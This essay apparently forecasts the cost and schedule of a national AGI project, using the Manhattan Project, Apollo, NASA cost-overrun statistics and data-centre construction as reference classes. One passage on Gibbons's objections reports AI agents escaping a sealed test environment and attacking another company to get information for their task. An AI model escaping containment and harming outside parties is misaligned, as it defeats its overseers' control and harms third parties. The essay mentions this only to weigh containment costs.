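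Most of Aschenbrenner's comparison is about why a government would start a project and how it would run it. He doesn't estimate how often such projects succeed, and he leaves open whether this one would be run competently. He also concedes that the project he describes would be "unprecedentedly privatized, for the WMD reference class". He compares the likely relationship between the government and the laboratories to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which resembles ordinary defence procurement at least as much as Los Alamos. A technology can also matter enormously in war without governments taking over its development. Modern armies depend on electricity, for example, but private firms did much of the work of developing it.

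*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), by John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas, comes closer to a forecasting argument. It describes a "runway sprint", a hugely funded engineering effort that begins once the main theoretical breakthroughs are in place. They have in mind a sprint of about three and a half years, like the Manhattan Project, or eight at most. Whether a sprint works depends on what they call the problem's surface area, meaning how easily it divides into parts that people can work on at the same time. In 1932 the US could have spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew yet how to divide the problem into parts.

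They suggest several signs that a sprint has become possible:

- researchers can list the sub-problems that remain
- they can estimate how much progress a given amount of money or computing would buy
- progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights
- there are several ways around each likely obstacle
- tests give quick results
- well-informed companies and governments start spending far more

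In 2020, Levin and Maas thought AGI was probably not yet close enough for a crash programme to reach, partly because no AI laboratory had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year. Spending no longer supports that view, since four American companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. But Levin and Maas accept that investors can be wrong, and spending is only one sign of how close AGI is.

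The new spending also creates a problem for their definition of a sprint. They describe it as having 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, more than private companies could fund. A quarter of the $725 billion is about $181 billion, and ten times that is $1.8 trillion a year, or roughly 6% of American GDP. A government could therefore match the Manhattan Project's peak share of 0.4% and still fall well short of their definition.

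### Objections to the Manhattan framing

Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy in the wrong direction. Her first objection is that authority over AI is less accountable than authority over nuclear weapons. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters elect presidents, Congress can impeach them and officers can refuse an unlawful order. The heads of AI companies also make decisions that could harm millions of people, but they answer mainly to investors.

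Gibbons then compares how the two technologies are kept under control. The US military guards its nuclear weapons and builds systems to prevent unauthorised use, while AI companies make money by getting their models to as many users as possible. She also cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. She concludes that nuclear weapons look much easier to keep under control than advanced AI.

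In discussing the Manhattan Project, she recalls that Albert Einstein came to regret signing the 1939 letter that warned Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. She wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of AI, which is hard to reconcile with a race.

The question of control matters more to a forecast of cost or schedule than the question of authority, which has little bearing on either. A state project could avoid some of the control problem by keeping its model off the market, but it would still have to contain a system that might escape on its own. The planners of 1942 did not include anything like this in their estimates, so a forecaster who uses the wartime record should add time and money for containment separately.

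The historian Adam Tooze raises a different objection in a column that Caixin published in Chinese as *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026). He thinks the comparison with Los Alamos sanitises the present, because AI grew out of the private sector and the commercial logic of search engines and advertising. If he's right, the comparison is weakest for a project's early years, when a government would still be catching up with the companies or taking them over.

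### The estimates and the results

A committee under the physicist Arthur Compton made the first American cost estimate in November 1941. According to the Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010), the committee estimated that separating enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosion, would cost $50–100 million. In June 1942 Roosevelt received a plan costing $85 million. According to the physicist Cameron Reed, it covered a centrifuge plant, an electromagnetic plant, a pilot plant for gaseous diffusion, a heavy water plant, a reactor and more research.

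General Leslie Groves took charge that September. He recalled in his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending in a normal week* (2025), that nobody had expected the whole project to cost as much as $100 million. Three months later, in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, asked for about $400 million for the entire programme, including operating costs. He warned that nobody could estimate the amount "even approximately because of the many completely unknown factors."

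Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December 1942, and it eventually cost more than $2 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*. The overrun depends on which estimate serves as the baseline:

from December 1942: (2,000 ÷ 400) − 1 = 400%

from June 1942: (2,000 ÷ 85) − 1 ≈ 2,250%

The two baselines are only six months apart, and Roosevelt approved both plans. But the June plan had a narrower scope, with only a pilot plant for gaseous diffusion, so part of the 2,250% comes from work that the June estimate didn't include. Bush gave two reasons for the increase. Scientists had raised their estimate of the material needed for an efficient bomb from 5–10 kilograms to 25, which meant larger plants. The planners had also hoped in June to cut four production methods to one or two, but in December they still had three.

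The December figure is the better baseline because it covers the whole programme and coincides with the decision to build. It isn't entirely certain, because the Department of Energy says Bush's submission itemised $500 million, while the document itself gives $400 million. The larger figure would lower the overrun to 300%. These overruns are not adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose by about a tenth between 1942 and 1945, so the real overrun would be at least 350% on the $400 million baseline.

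The final cost also depends on which spending is counted. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives about $20 billion in 1996 prices for spending up to August 1945. That figure excludes what the Army Air Forces spent on modifying 46 bombers and training the crews who would drop the weapon. A forecaster who defined completion as having a bomb ready to drop would need to include those costs.

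The planners did much better on the schedule, at least by the end of 1942. Their forecasts had moved around a good deal before then:

| Date of forecast | Expected date of a bomb |
|---|---|
| May 1941, Compton's committee | Not before 1945 |
| July 1941, British committee | About two years away |
| March 1942, Bush | Possible in 1944 |
| May 1942, American programme chiefs | Six bombs by July 1944 |
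| December 1942, Bush | A good chance of regular production by mid-1945 |

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls the May 1942 prediction optimistic, and some of those involved had even thought January 1944 possible. By December, Bush saw an extremely small chance of producing bombs at the desired rate of one a month before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945 and a good chance by mid-1945.

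The US dropped the first bomb on 6 August 1945, which was 965 days after Bush's report. The report's forecast of the end of June had allowed 928 days, so the schedule overrun was about 4%. The overrun against the May forecast was about 52%, which understates the miss because that forecast was for six bombs. The most accurate early forecast was also the oldest. It came from Compton's committee and had disappointed Bush.

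### What bought the speed

A programme that costs five times its estimate and finishes almost on time has probably used money to save time. The clearest example is the decision to develop several methods of making bomb material in parallel. In May 1942 Bush asked his deputy, James Conant, for recommendations on every approach "regardless of cost", and the programme chiefs could not agree on which was best. Conant could either back one method or spend hundreds of millions of dollars pursuing them all.

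By December the planned spending included $150 million for a gaseous diffusion plant, $100 million for plutonium reactors, $20 million for heavy water and $10 million for a small electromagnetic plant. A committee of engineers under Warren K. Lewis had just reviewed the methods. Its members thought gaseous diffusion had the best overall chance and doubted that the electromagnetic method was practical, because it would need at least 22,000 cells to make a kilogram a day. Conant disagreed, and they compromised on a larger electromagnetic plant.

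He turned out to be right to keep it. In his April 1945 *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves explained that the electromagnetic plant had so far brought the uranium to the required purity. Sections of the diffusion plant were still being finished, and the project was also starting to feed in uranium from thermal diffusion, a method that government advisers had dismissed in 1940. If the planners had funded only the reviewers' favourite in 1942, they would have saved a good deal of money but might well have had no uranium bomb in August 1945.

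The Manhattan Project also saved time by overlapping steps that engineers usually complete in order. Bush's committee planned to start on a diffusion plant of 4,600 units without waiting for the results of a ten-stage trial plant. Few companies would have signed contracts if the government had not agreed to take on their risks, including a very slight chance that an accident would destroy all life over a large area.

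An AGI project could fund several approaches too, but the benefit would depend on how it was organised. Rival laboratories already work in parallel, and a forced merger might leave fewer independent attempts. Laboratories training similar models aren't taking separate routes, because the same obstacle could stop them all. Parallel work would also divide the computing power. If four teams shared a fixed stock of chips equally, each would have a quarter of them.

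The second advantage was priority for scarce materials. Bush warned that without the highest priorities he could not predict a date, and that delays might make the project not worth continuing for wartime use. According to *Groves takes command*, Groves got the rating he wanted by threatening to tell Roosevelt that the War Production Board's refusal would force the project's cancellation. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James B. Conant’s Interview*, Conant later called the top AAA rating a turning point.

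In practice, the Manhattan Project's priority was more selective. The Manhattan District's *General Priorities Program*, part of the project's official history, explains that the overall rating stayed level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention. It was AA-3 in July 1942 and rose to AA-1 only in July 1944. The authority to give a AAA rating to individual orders that would otherwise have held up the work helped the project. The Defense Production Act could similarly prioritise an AGI project's orders for transformers or turbines, but it gives much less help with advanced chips made in Taiwan, where an American priority order doesn't bind the manufacturer.

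The official history says that in early 1942 the project went from "too little money and no deadlines" to plenty of money and too little time. Groves knew that funds would be available as long as the White House supported him, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that secrecy let him make decisions with little regard for normal peacetime politics. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011) treats Bush's $400 million request as an early case of secret military funding.

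A peacetime AGI project is unlikely to have the same freedom to overspend. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to be involved, partly because of the sums, and thinks the Senate should probably confirm the project's main officials. If legislators can refuse extra money, a project whose costs have risen fivefold will probably slow down, drop some of its approaches or stop. The 4% schedule overrun is therefore a poor guide for a project without unlimited funding.

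### Adding the programmes that failed or came late

The Manhattan Project is famous because it worked, and a reference class containing only that project has a 100% success rate. Adding other wartime weapons programmes lowers that rate only slowly at first. Aschenbrenner notes that the B-29 bomber cost more than the atomic bomb. It entered combat in 1944 and carried both atomic bombs dropped on Japan. Germany's V-2 rocket also met its technical goal, but Germany began firing it at London in September 1944, too late to change the course of the war.

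The success rate falls when the reference class includes the other bomb programmes. Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942, Japan's research produced no weapon, and the Soviet Union began work during the war but didn't test its first bomb until 1949.

| Programmes counted | Reached the technical goal during the war | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1 of 1 | 100% |
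| Plus the B-29 and V-2 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Plus the German and Japanese bomb programmes | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Plus the Soviet bomb programme | 3 of 6 | 50% |

If success also means arriving in time to affect the outcome of the war, the V-2 no longer counts as a success and the rate is two in six, or 33%. If only bomb programmes count, the rate is one in four. The standard 95% interval for one success in four runs from about 1% to 81%, so the data rule out almost nothing. These six programmes are also just the ones that come easily to mind. A list compiled from wartime budgets would probably include weapons that few people remember.

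Germany's place in the table is also debatable. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) reports that the armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, which would be too late, and that Germany needed the materials and labour for other weapons. One could count Germany as a failure, or exclude it because it never had a full project. If it is excluded, the only bomb programme that a government fully funded during the war is the one that succeeded.

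But leaving Germany out removes a forecast that looks rather good in hindsight: three to four years from June 1942. The Americans, with far greater resources, took three years and two months, although their own programme chiefs had predicted about two years in May. The Germans gave up partly because they believed a longer estimate. If optimistic planners are more likely to get approval, the projects that go ahead will tend to have estimates that are too low, and so overrun even when the engineers do nothing wrong. One pair of countries can't establish that, especially with such different resources, but the same thing could easily happen with AGI.

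Levin and Maas also have a selection problem. They support the idea that AGI will have a runway by listing five large projects that engineers completed, from the Manhattan Project to the Large Hadron Collider, which gives a success rate of five out of five. In a footnote they mention a failed American AI programme of the 1980s, which would lower the rate to five out of six, or 83%. They then imagine ten attempts at AGI, nine of which start too early, which gives 10%. They only want to show that a sprint is plausible enough to study, and one success in ten would be enough for that. But a government deciding whether to pay for a particular attempt needs to know which of these rates is closest to the true one.

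Modern weapons programmes provide many more cases for comparing costs. If a project has a baseline of $100 billion, the Oxford table's average defence overrun of 49% would bring its final cost to $149 billion, and the Manhattan Project's 400% would bring it to $500 billion. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog cites a claim by the watchdog group POGO that it is not unusual for a defence project to cost six times its first estimate. Overruns that large look rare in the Oxford data, which start from a later and usually higher estimate.

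### How well the class fits an AGI project

The largest mismatch between the wartime programmes and an AGI project is in how much planners knew about the goal. By December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had achieved a controlled chain reaction, and physicists told the programme's reviewers that uranium-235 was at least 95% likely to be explosive, though they were less certain about plutonium. The government committed most of the money after the main scientific question was nearly settled. Nobody has a comparable basis for saying that a given training run will produce AGI. A forecaster who expects present methods to work with more computing power could treat the wartime record as relevant. One who thinks AGI still needs a new idea would find a closer comparison in the nuclear physics of the 1930s, when extra money would have achieved much less.

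It was also much easier to tell when a bomb was finished than it would be with AGI, but the physical work is a closer match. The Manhattan Project's thousands of similar diffusion units and electromagnetic cells resemble a data centre full of identical chips more than they resemble a single large reactor. Even so, the project overran by 400%, against 120% for the average nuclear power station. Repetition did not keep its costs down; its designers were still working out what to repeat when construction began.

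Urgency and rivals are the usual reasons for choosing this class, but they should be interpreted with care. Bush admitted that comparisons with the enemy's progress were "nearly pure speculation". He thought Germany might be six months to a year ahead, but Germany had decided against a crash programme six months earlier. Fear of a rival kept the programme funded whether or not the rival was racing. An AGI project would have better information about some of its competitors, because companies sell access to their models.

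The Manhattan Project is a useful warning of how high costs could go in a rushed programme with several technical routes and an unfinished design, but one project is much too small a sample to set a P80. Its schedule is a fair comparison only if the AGI project has similar priority and can keep spending when costs rise. The list of wartime programmes is too short to give more than a very rough range for the chance of failure.

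## Space programmes as the comparison

Space programmes give a forecaster more cases than wartime programmes, which are too few to show how badly a rushed project can go. They include Apollo, a famous success, and more than a hundred lesser-known projects, most of them also run by NASA. Apollo put astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, within President Kennedy's deadline, for about $25 billion in the dollars of the time. Whether it stayed within budget depends on which of several early estimates is used as the baseline.

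### The estimates of 1961

In December 1960 President Eisenhower's science adviser told the cabinet that a Moon landing might cost $26–38 billion. Seamans, who was NASA's general manager, recalls in his memoir *Project Apollo* that the room filled with sighs.

Seven weeks later a NASA group under George Low, who ran planning for crewed flight, estimated the cost at $7 billion, with $3 billion for the spacecraft and $4 billion for the rockets. The group was preparing a paper to support NASA's budget request in Congress, and had been told in January that specific dates and costs were not yet possible. Its estimate left out the Gemini flights, on which NASA later practised docking in orbit, and allowed far too little for buildings and operations.

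James Webb, who took over NASA that February, raised the figure sharply. The accounts of how he did it are second-hand and don't quite agree. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, quotes a version in which managers padded the $7 billion to $10–12 billion, and within hours Webb changed it to $20 billion before sending it to Vice President Johnson. *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, citing a biography of Webb, says he rejected a $10 billion estimate because it assumed that everything would work every time. His staff came back with $13 billion, and he told Congress that Apollo would cost upwards of $20 billion. In both versions he called the increase an "administrator's discount".

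The $20 billion figure is better supported. *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities* reports that Webb gave Kennedy an estimate of more than that two days after Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, and that Kennedy found it too high to decide at once. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* adds that Webb had a political motive for padding the estimate: he wanted NASA to be able to finish even if it didn't get its full budget requests, as happened later in the decade.

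Some larger figures from the period cover more than Apollo. According to Aviation Week's *From The Archives*, Webb's June 1961 figure of $25–30 billion was for five years of the whole space programme. His 1963 projection of more than $35 billion was for all of NASA through 1970.

### Whether Apollo overran

NASA told Congress in 1973 that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion. *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier, 2019) rebuilt the total from NASA's yearly budget submissions and internal reports and got $25.8 billion, within 1.6% of the official figure. Of this, $20.6 billion was direct costs, and the rest was buildings, salaries and other overheads. Quoted costs of about $20 billion usually leave out the overheads. Adding Gemini and the robotic Moon probes brings the total to $28 billion.

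Set against Dreier's $25.8 billion, the early estimates give very different answers:

| Estimate | Amount | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's science panel, December 1960 | $26–38 billion | −1% to −32% |
| Low's group, February 1961 | $7 billion | 269% |
| NASA managers, spring 1961 | $10–12 billion | 115% to 158% |
| Webb, spring 1961 | $20 billion | 29% |

The science panel's low figure was the additional cost of a landing, beyond the cost of earlier flights around the Earth and Moon, so it was less accurate than it looks. The 269% overrun figure is a little unfair to Low's group, because it compares an estimate for spacecraft and rockets with a total that includes space centres. Dreier puts spacecraft and rockets at $17.5 billion, which makes the overrun 150%.

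Webb's figure is the best match for the usual baseline, because it was the one Kennedy had when he committed to the landing in May 1961. The 29% probably overstates the overrun, because Dreier's total runs to 1973 and includes the landings after the first, whereas NASA's $20 billion ran only to the end of the decade. Inflation also accounts for part of the difference. American consumer prices rose by about 8% between 1961 and 1966, so if Webb's figure was in 1961 prices, the real overrun was nearer 19%.

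Webb's estimate was already 67% to 100% above his managers' $10–12 billion, and 186% above the figure from Low's group. A forecaster who added only 29% to a technical team's estimate for an AGI project would leave out the margin Webb had already added. If the team's estimate was $100 billion, applying the overrun on Webb's estimate would give a final cost of $129 billion, while applying the overrun on the Low group's estimate would give $369 billion. The forecaster has to find out who has already adjusted the figure, and by how much, because adding 269% to an estimate that a cautious official had already doubled would count the same risk twice.

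### How NASA met the deadline

Webb also added a margin to the schedule. Seamans recalls that a draft of Kennedy's speech promised a landing in 1967, and that Webb telephoned the speechwriter to ask for a looser date. They settled on the end of the decade. Counting from the speech, Apollo took about 5% less time to reach the Moon than that deadline allowed, but 24% more than a deadline at the end of 1967 would have allowed.

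Low's group forecast the date of the Moon landing far more accurately than the cost. It expected a landing in 1968 or 1969 if spacecraft could meet and dock in space, and NASA did use a docking method. The atomic bomb programme also cost much more than forecast, but its forecast date was accurate.

Extra money had less effect on Apollo's schedule, though. In October 1962, when NASA was still aiming for a landing in late 1967, Webb wrote to Kennedy about speeding it up. He estimated that landing in late 1966 would cost another $1.7 billion over two budget years, but stressed that this figure was preliminary. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, a historical commentary on the White House meeting that followed, casts doubt on whether the money would have helped. By September 1963 the programme was slipping so badly that George Mueller, the new head of crewed flight, calculated that the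 landing might not happen until 1971.

Mueller recovered the time by cutting tests. Engineers had planned to test the Saturn rockets stage by stage, but he had them test all the stages together. He also cut the planned uncrewed flights of the Saturn V from six to three, and NASA flew only two. A fire on the launch pad in January 1967 then delayed the programme by more than a year. The lunar module was the last essential part to be ready, in the summer of 1969, because its designers had technical problems that they could not have solved sooner with more money.

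An AGI project with plenty of chips could get stuck in the same way on one unsolved research problem. It could also save time by testing less, as Mueller did. With AI that might mean running fewer safety evaluations, so a forecaster who uses Apollo's schedule should ask whether that would be allowed.

### Extreme overruns

Prince and Smart, in *Being Certain About Uncertainty*, studied cost growth in a much larger set of 132 or 133 projects (the paper gives both numbers), mostly NASA's. They measured growth from the systems requirements review, an early point at which NASA checks what the system has to do, before it completes a preliminary design. They defined extreme growth as 100% or more. They admit the threshold is arbitrary, but growth of 25% to 50% was too common in space projects to attract much notice.

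The median project overran by 35% and the average one by 56%. Seventeen projects came in on or under their estimates, and 18 at least doubled them. The worst overran by 498%. The 97 aerospace projects in the Oxford table have a similar average overrun, 60%, even though it is measured from a later baseline.

To turn these results into odds, Prince and Smart needed a curve that fitted them. They began with a lognormal distribution, which makes sense if a project's cost keeps changing by some random percentage of what it has already reached. Many such changes multiplied together give a skewed curve whose logarithm is bell-shaped. It fitted well up to the 80th percentile but made the largest overruns look much too rare. They therefore replaced the top fifth with a Pareto distribution, which has this general form:

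chance of an overrun above x = (θ ÷ (x + θ))^α

Here θ sets the scale and α sets how quickly the tail thins out. The two curves nearly agree on the chance that a cost will double, and then separate quickly:

| Size of overrun | Chance of exceeding it, Pareto | Chance of exceeding it, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 12.5% |
| 250% | 4% | 1.1% |
| 500% | 1.6% | 0.06% |
| 1,000% | 0.64% | 0.001% |
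| 2,000% | 0.25% | 0.000007% |

In the Pareto column, overruns from 250% upwards become only about 2.5 times rarer with each doubling in size, which implies an α of about 1.3. The theoretical variance is infinite for any α below 2, so the standard deviation of past overruns is a poor guide to how bad the next one could be. The odds beyond 500% are extrapolated, because no project in the data overran by that much.

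The choice of curve hardly affects the P80 estimate. By a rough interpolation, both curves give an uplift of about 80% at P80, so a $100 billion estimate would become $180 billion, compared with $135 billion at P50. The choice matters a great deal, however, if a government wants to know whether the cost could reach $600 billion.

Prince and Smart suggest that the Pareto tail applies when a project has both cutting-edge technology and extremely high priority. Otherwise, the government can cancel it or cut it back before the cost grows too large. Their data don't test this hypothesis directly, but it is plausible, and a national AGI project would almost certainly meet both conditions.

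The James Webb Space Telescope is named after the administrator who nearly tripled Apollo's cost estimate, but its own planners started from a low figure. Prince recalls that he and others learned at a 1996 gathering that their job was to show how NASA could build the telescope for $1 billion. They called their costs "realistic and conservative", although they knew that the smaller Hubble telescope had cost more than $3.3 billion to develop. By 2018 the cost had grown by about 550%. (The paper prints 5.5%, which doesn't fit its remark that the growth exceeded anything in the database.) The odds of growth that large are 1 in 2,940 under the lognormal curve and 1 in 70 under the Pareto curve.

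The James Webb Space Telescope launched in December 2021 and works, so it counts as a very large overrun, not a failure. Prince and Smart conclude that a price imposed before anyone has made an estimate is a very bad sign. An AGI budget derived from Apollo's share of GDP would be such a price.

They also tried to predict which projects would at least double in cost, using features such as complexity, initial budget and planned duration. Of the 69 projects, 17 did. Their model flagged 7 of these, along with 11 projects that did not double. Its predictions were correct for 48 projects, or 70%, whereas predicting that no project would double would have been correct for 52. The flags were still somewhat informative, since 39% of flagged projects doubled, compared with 25% of all projects. But a sponsor who claims to know that a project will avoid such an overrun would need much better evidence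 than this.

### NASA's more recent projects

NASA's recent record looks better by the number of projects that limited cost growth, but the total overrun is still large. In 2025, *NASA Assessments of Major Projects*, by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 30 of 53 major projects had kept development cost growth below 15%, the level at which NASA must notify Congress. GAO's *NASA* (2026) covers 18 projects in development, with combined overruns of nearly $4.7 billion and 14 years of delay. The Orion crew capsule accounts for about $3.5 billion of the overrun, on a baseline of $6.8 billion.

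Much of the apparent improvement comes from a later baseline. GAO measures from when NASA approves a project for building, after the team has finished developing the technology and produced a preliminary design. In Prince and Smart's results for 13 missions, the average overrun was 23.9% when measured from the earlier requirements review, but the same missions came in 2.7% under the later baseline.

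GAO's totals also change as projects enter and leave its portfolio. Orion left after its launch in April 2026, and two other late projects have also finished. Their departure will take more than $4 billion off the combined overrun without any improvement in the remaining projects.

The same assessment gives some evidence on failure, which tables of finished projects can't provide, and it shows that even the agency that ran Apollo can have projects cancelled. During the review, NASA cancelled one of its 36 major projects and paused or stopped work on seven others, including a planned space station in lunar orbit. Together these made up 22% of the portfolio in about a year. The year was unusual, because there was a new plan for the Moon missions and the White House wanted to cancel 19 of the 36 projects. Some of the paused work may also resume in another form.

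### Budgeting at 70% joint confidence

NASA's policy is to budget large spaceflight projects at a 70% joint confidence level, or a 70% chance of meeting both the cost and the schedule. Analysts give the costs and durations in the plan a range of possible values, add risks such as a failed test, and simulate the whole project thousands of times, recording the final cost and finishing date of each run. They then look for a budget and a date such that at least 70% of the runs stay within both.

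This is stricter than a P70 for cost alone. If cost and schedule varied independently, each would need a confidence level of about 84%, because 0.84 × 0.84 is roughly 0.70. In practice, late projects tend to be expensive, so the level needed for each is between 70% and 84%.

The 13 missions that Prince and Smart compared had all used this method. In a million random draws of 13 projects from the larger set, only 3.8% had an average overrun as low as that of the 13 missions, and a separate test gave a p-value of 5.7%. Prince and Smart call the results promising but inconclusive. The sample is even weaker evidence about extreme overruns. None of the 13 missions doubled in cost, but if one project in seven doubles in cost, a random group of 13 has about a 13% chance of containing none that do.

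The simulation also depends on the ranges that analysts feed into it. Prince and Smart complain that analysts habitually use triangular distributions, which have a fixed maximum. A simulation that uses them can easily leave out an overrun like the space telescope's.

The method has a more basic difficulty with an AGI project. Every run of the simulation has to end, but some attempts at AGI might never succeed at any price. Those runs count as misses, so the joint confidence can't be higher than the chance of success. If that chance is 60%, no combination of budget and deadline can reach 70% joint confidence. If it is 80%, reaching 70% requires the budget and deadline to hold in 87.5% of the runs that succeed (0.7 ÷ 0.8).

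NASA also sets its baseline only when the technology is ready, and most of the work in an AGI project is developing the technology. A project that followed NASA's rules strictly might spend nearly all its money before it had an official baseline. A government could instead apply the 70% rule to the parts it knows how to plan, such as data centres, and approve the research in stages, estimating each stage's chance of success separately.

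### How far a Moon landing resembles AGI

Kennedy's goal was to land a man on the Moon and return him safely to Earth, and anyone with a television could tell whether NASA had done it. NASA couldn't save money by settling for a flight around the Moon, so its problems appeared as higher costs, delays and fewer tests. Apollo's cost record is therefore a fair comparison only for an AGI project whose managers can't lower the target to hide an overrun.

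The physics of a Moon landing was also known. Low's group believed that a landing would need no inventions or breakthroughs, and this was broadly right, although the engineering was very hard. Researchers have no similar agreement about whether AGI needs breakthroughs, so Apollo's costs, like those of the atomic bomb, are a useful guide only if present methods turn out to be enough.

The state was Apollo's only customer. NASA spent between 80% and 90% of its budget on contracts, and the number of contractor employees on the programme grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. Being the only customer didn't keep prices down. North American Aviation substantially raised its cost estimate within months of winning the contract for the main spacecraft. But NASA did not have to outbid private buyers for Moon rockets, whereas a state AGI project would compete for chips, electricity and researchers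 with companies that already spend more than Apollo did at its peak, even as a share of GDP. The project would be most likely to exceed its cost estimate where it had to buy the same things as those companies at the same time.

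## Construction of data centres and power plants as the comparison

Chips, buildings and electricity would take much of an AGI project's budget, and companies have been buying all three on a vast scale since 2024. Forecasters therefore have a record of nearly the same physical work, some of it only months old. The wartime and space programmes provide no record as similar or as recent. But construction projects range from solar farms, which hardly overrun, to nuclear power stations, which overrun by 120% on average, and the forecaster has to decide where in that range a data centre falls.

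### What the money buys

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers, and developers usually describe its size by the electrical power it can draw. IT power is the amount the computing equipment can draw. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and other overheads, and is typically about 1.3 times the IT power.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion for each gigawatt (GW) of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of this, or 68%. The other $14 billion pays for land, buildings, labour, and electrical and cooling equipment. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on estimates by the brokerage Bernstein, puts generators and turbines at about 6% of the total, transformers at 5%, backup power supplies at 4% and cooling at 4%.

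Electricity costs surprisingly little by comparison. In a separate model, Epoch AI spreads the cost of the equipment over its working life and gets a total of $8.5 billion a year for a site with 1 GW of IT power. The model's inputs imply this electricity bill:

1,000 MW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $83.40 per MWh ≈ $0.59 billion a year

The 1.14 covers overheads such as cooling, and the 0.71 is the average share of the site's capacity in use. Electricity is therefore about 7% of the annual cost. Paying double for it all year would cost about as much as leaving the finished site idle for 25 days, so a developer whose chips have arrived has good reason to buy expensive power if it is available sooner. The trade-off depends on how long the chips remain useful, because the annual cost rises to about $13 billion if they last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

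### Why repetition helps

In *Four Ways to Scale Up*, Flyvbjerg (2021) explains the differences between types of construction using a programme to build 20,000 schools and classrooms in Nepal, which he helped plan in the 1990s. The planners chose three basic designs for different mountain slopes. Builders covered 19 districts in about a year, then applied what they had learned to the next ones. The programme finished years ahead of schedule.

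A builder who repeats a unit can correct a mistake in the next one, or test a design on a few units before ordering thousands. Most nuclear power stations are largely one-offs, so their builders have to get them right the first time, which Flyvbjerg thinks people are bad at. Modules also limit the damage when something goes wrong. Flyvbjerg and colleagues define a module as a unit whose parts depend strongly on one another but only weakly on other units. For example, if a solar panel fails, the rest of the farm keeps working.

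Repetition can also make each unit cheaper. In the 1930s the engineer Theodore Wright observed that every doubling of aircraft production cut the labour needed for another aircraft by 20%, so the eighth aircraft takes 0.8³, or 51%, of the labour of the first. But the unit cost of nuclear power has generally risen as countries built more. Overruns depend on the estimate as well as the cost, so even a cheap unit can overrun. Repetition reduces overruns mainly because planners already know what earlier units cost.

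The difference is largest among the worst projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that 8% of projects in their four modular types overran by more than half, compared with 19% of the rest. They fitted a Pareto curve to each group's overruns and got an α of 2.63 for the modular projects and 0.97 for the others. As with the space projects, a higher α means the tail thins out faster. On the modular curve, a final bill of at least four times the estimate is about a sixth as likely as one of at least twice the estimate, while on the other curve it is about half as likely. The 0.97 is a poor guide to power stations, though, because more than half of that group are IT projects.

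Speed is a rival explanation. Flyvbjerg notes that longer schedules tend to bring higher overruns, and wind and solar farms are quick to build. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The distinction matters for a national AGI project because it might build each data hall in months but would need years to build them all.

### Whether a data centre is modular

Flyvbjerg lists server farms among the things builders can expand by repetition, and his later work with colleagues names data centres as a modular type for which they still need data. The theory therefore predicts small overruns, but nobody has yet tested this on a large set of finished data centres.

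The computers fit the theory well. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 chips and uses over 100 kilowatts. A large site contains thousands of these racks in a few nearly identical buildings, and the owner can start using one building while contractors finish the next. In this respect a data centre is much more like a solar farm than like a nuclear reactor, which produces nothing until it is complete.

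Data centres resemble solar farms less closely outside the computer halls, because each site needs its own power supply, permits and cooling for the local climate. Identical buildings can also share a weakness. At Abilene in Texas, the main site of OpenAI's Stargate programme, winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling and shut down several buildings for days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. A very large training run also needs many buildings to work together, whereas a solar panel produces power on its own.

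A forecaster could therefore apply a different base rate to each part of the budget. Suppose the $30 billion of hardware overruns by 1%, like a solar farm, and the other $14 billion by 58%, like the average building in the 2026 Oxford data:

(30 × 1.01) + (14 × 1.58) = $52.4 billion

Adding the average overruns for the two parts gives a total of about $52.4 billion, 19% over the $44 billion estimate. Treating the whole site as a solar farm would give $44.4 billion, and treating it as a nuclear power station would give $96.8 billion. This addition works for averages but not for P80s, because the two parts are unlikely to reach their 80th percentiles together. The 1% overrun taken from solar farms is the least certain number in the calculation, because it assumes that chip prices hold. Berg and Ho acknowledge that a national project could raise them substantially.

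We can't tell from Epoch's cost figures which average is right. They come to about $38 billion per GW of IT power at every stage of xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis and at the older Colossus 1 nearby. This suggests that Epoch calculates cost mainly from capacity, in which case an overspend on building work would not show up in the figures.

### Planned and actual dates

The evidence on schedules is much better. xAI reportedly built the first stage of Colossus 1 in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years, a schedule overrun of −83%. Berg and Ho say that even 16 months is usually considered very impressive for a project of this kind. But the 122 days covered only the start of the site. According to Epoch AI's figures, the site's computing power doubled by February 2025 and kept growing for months afterwards.

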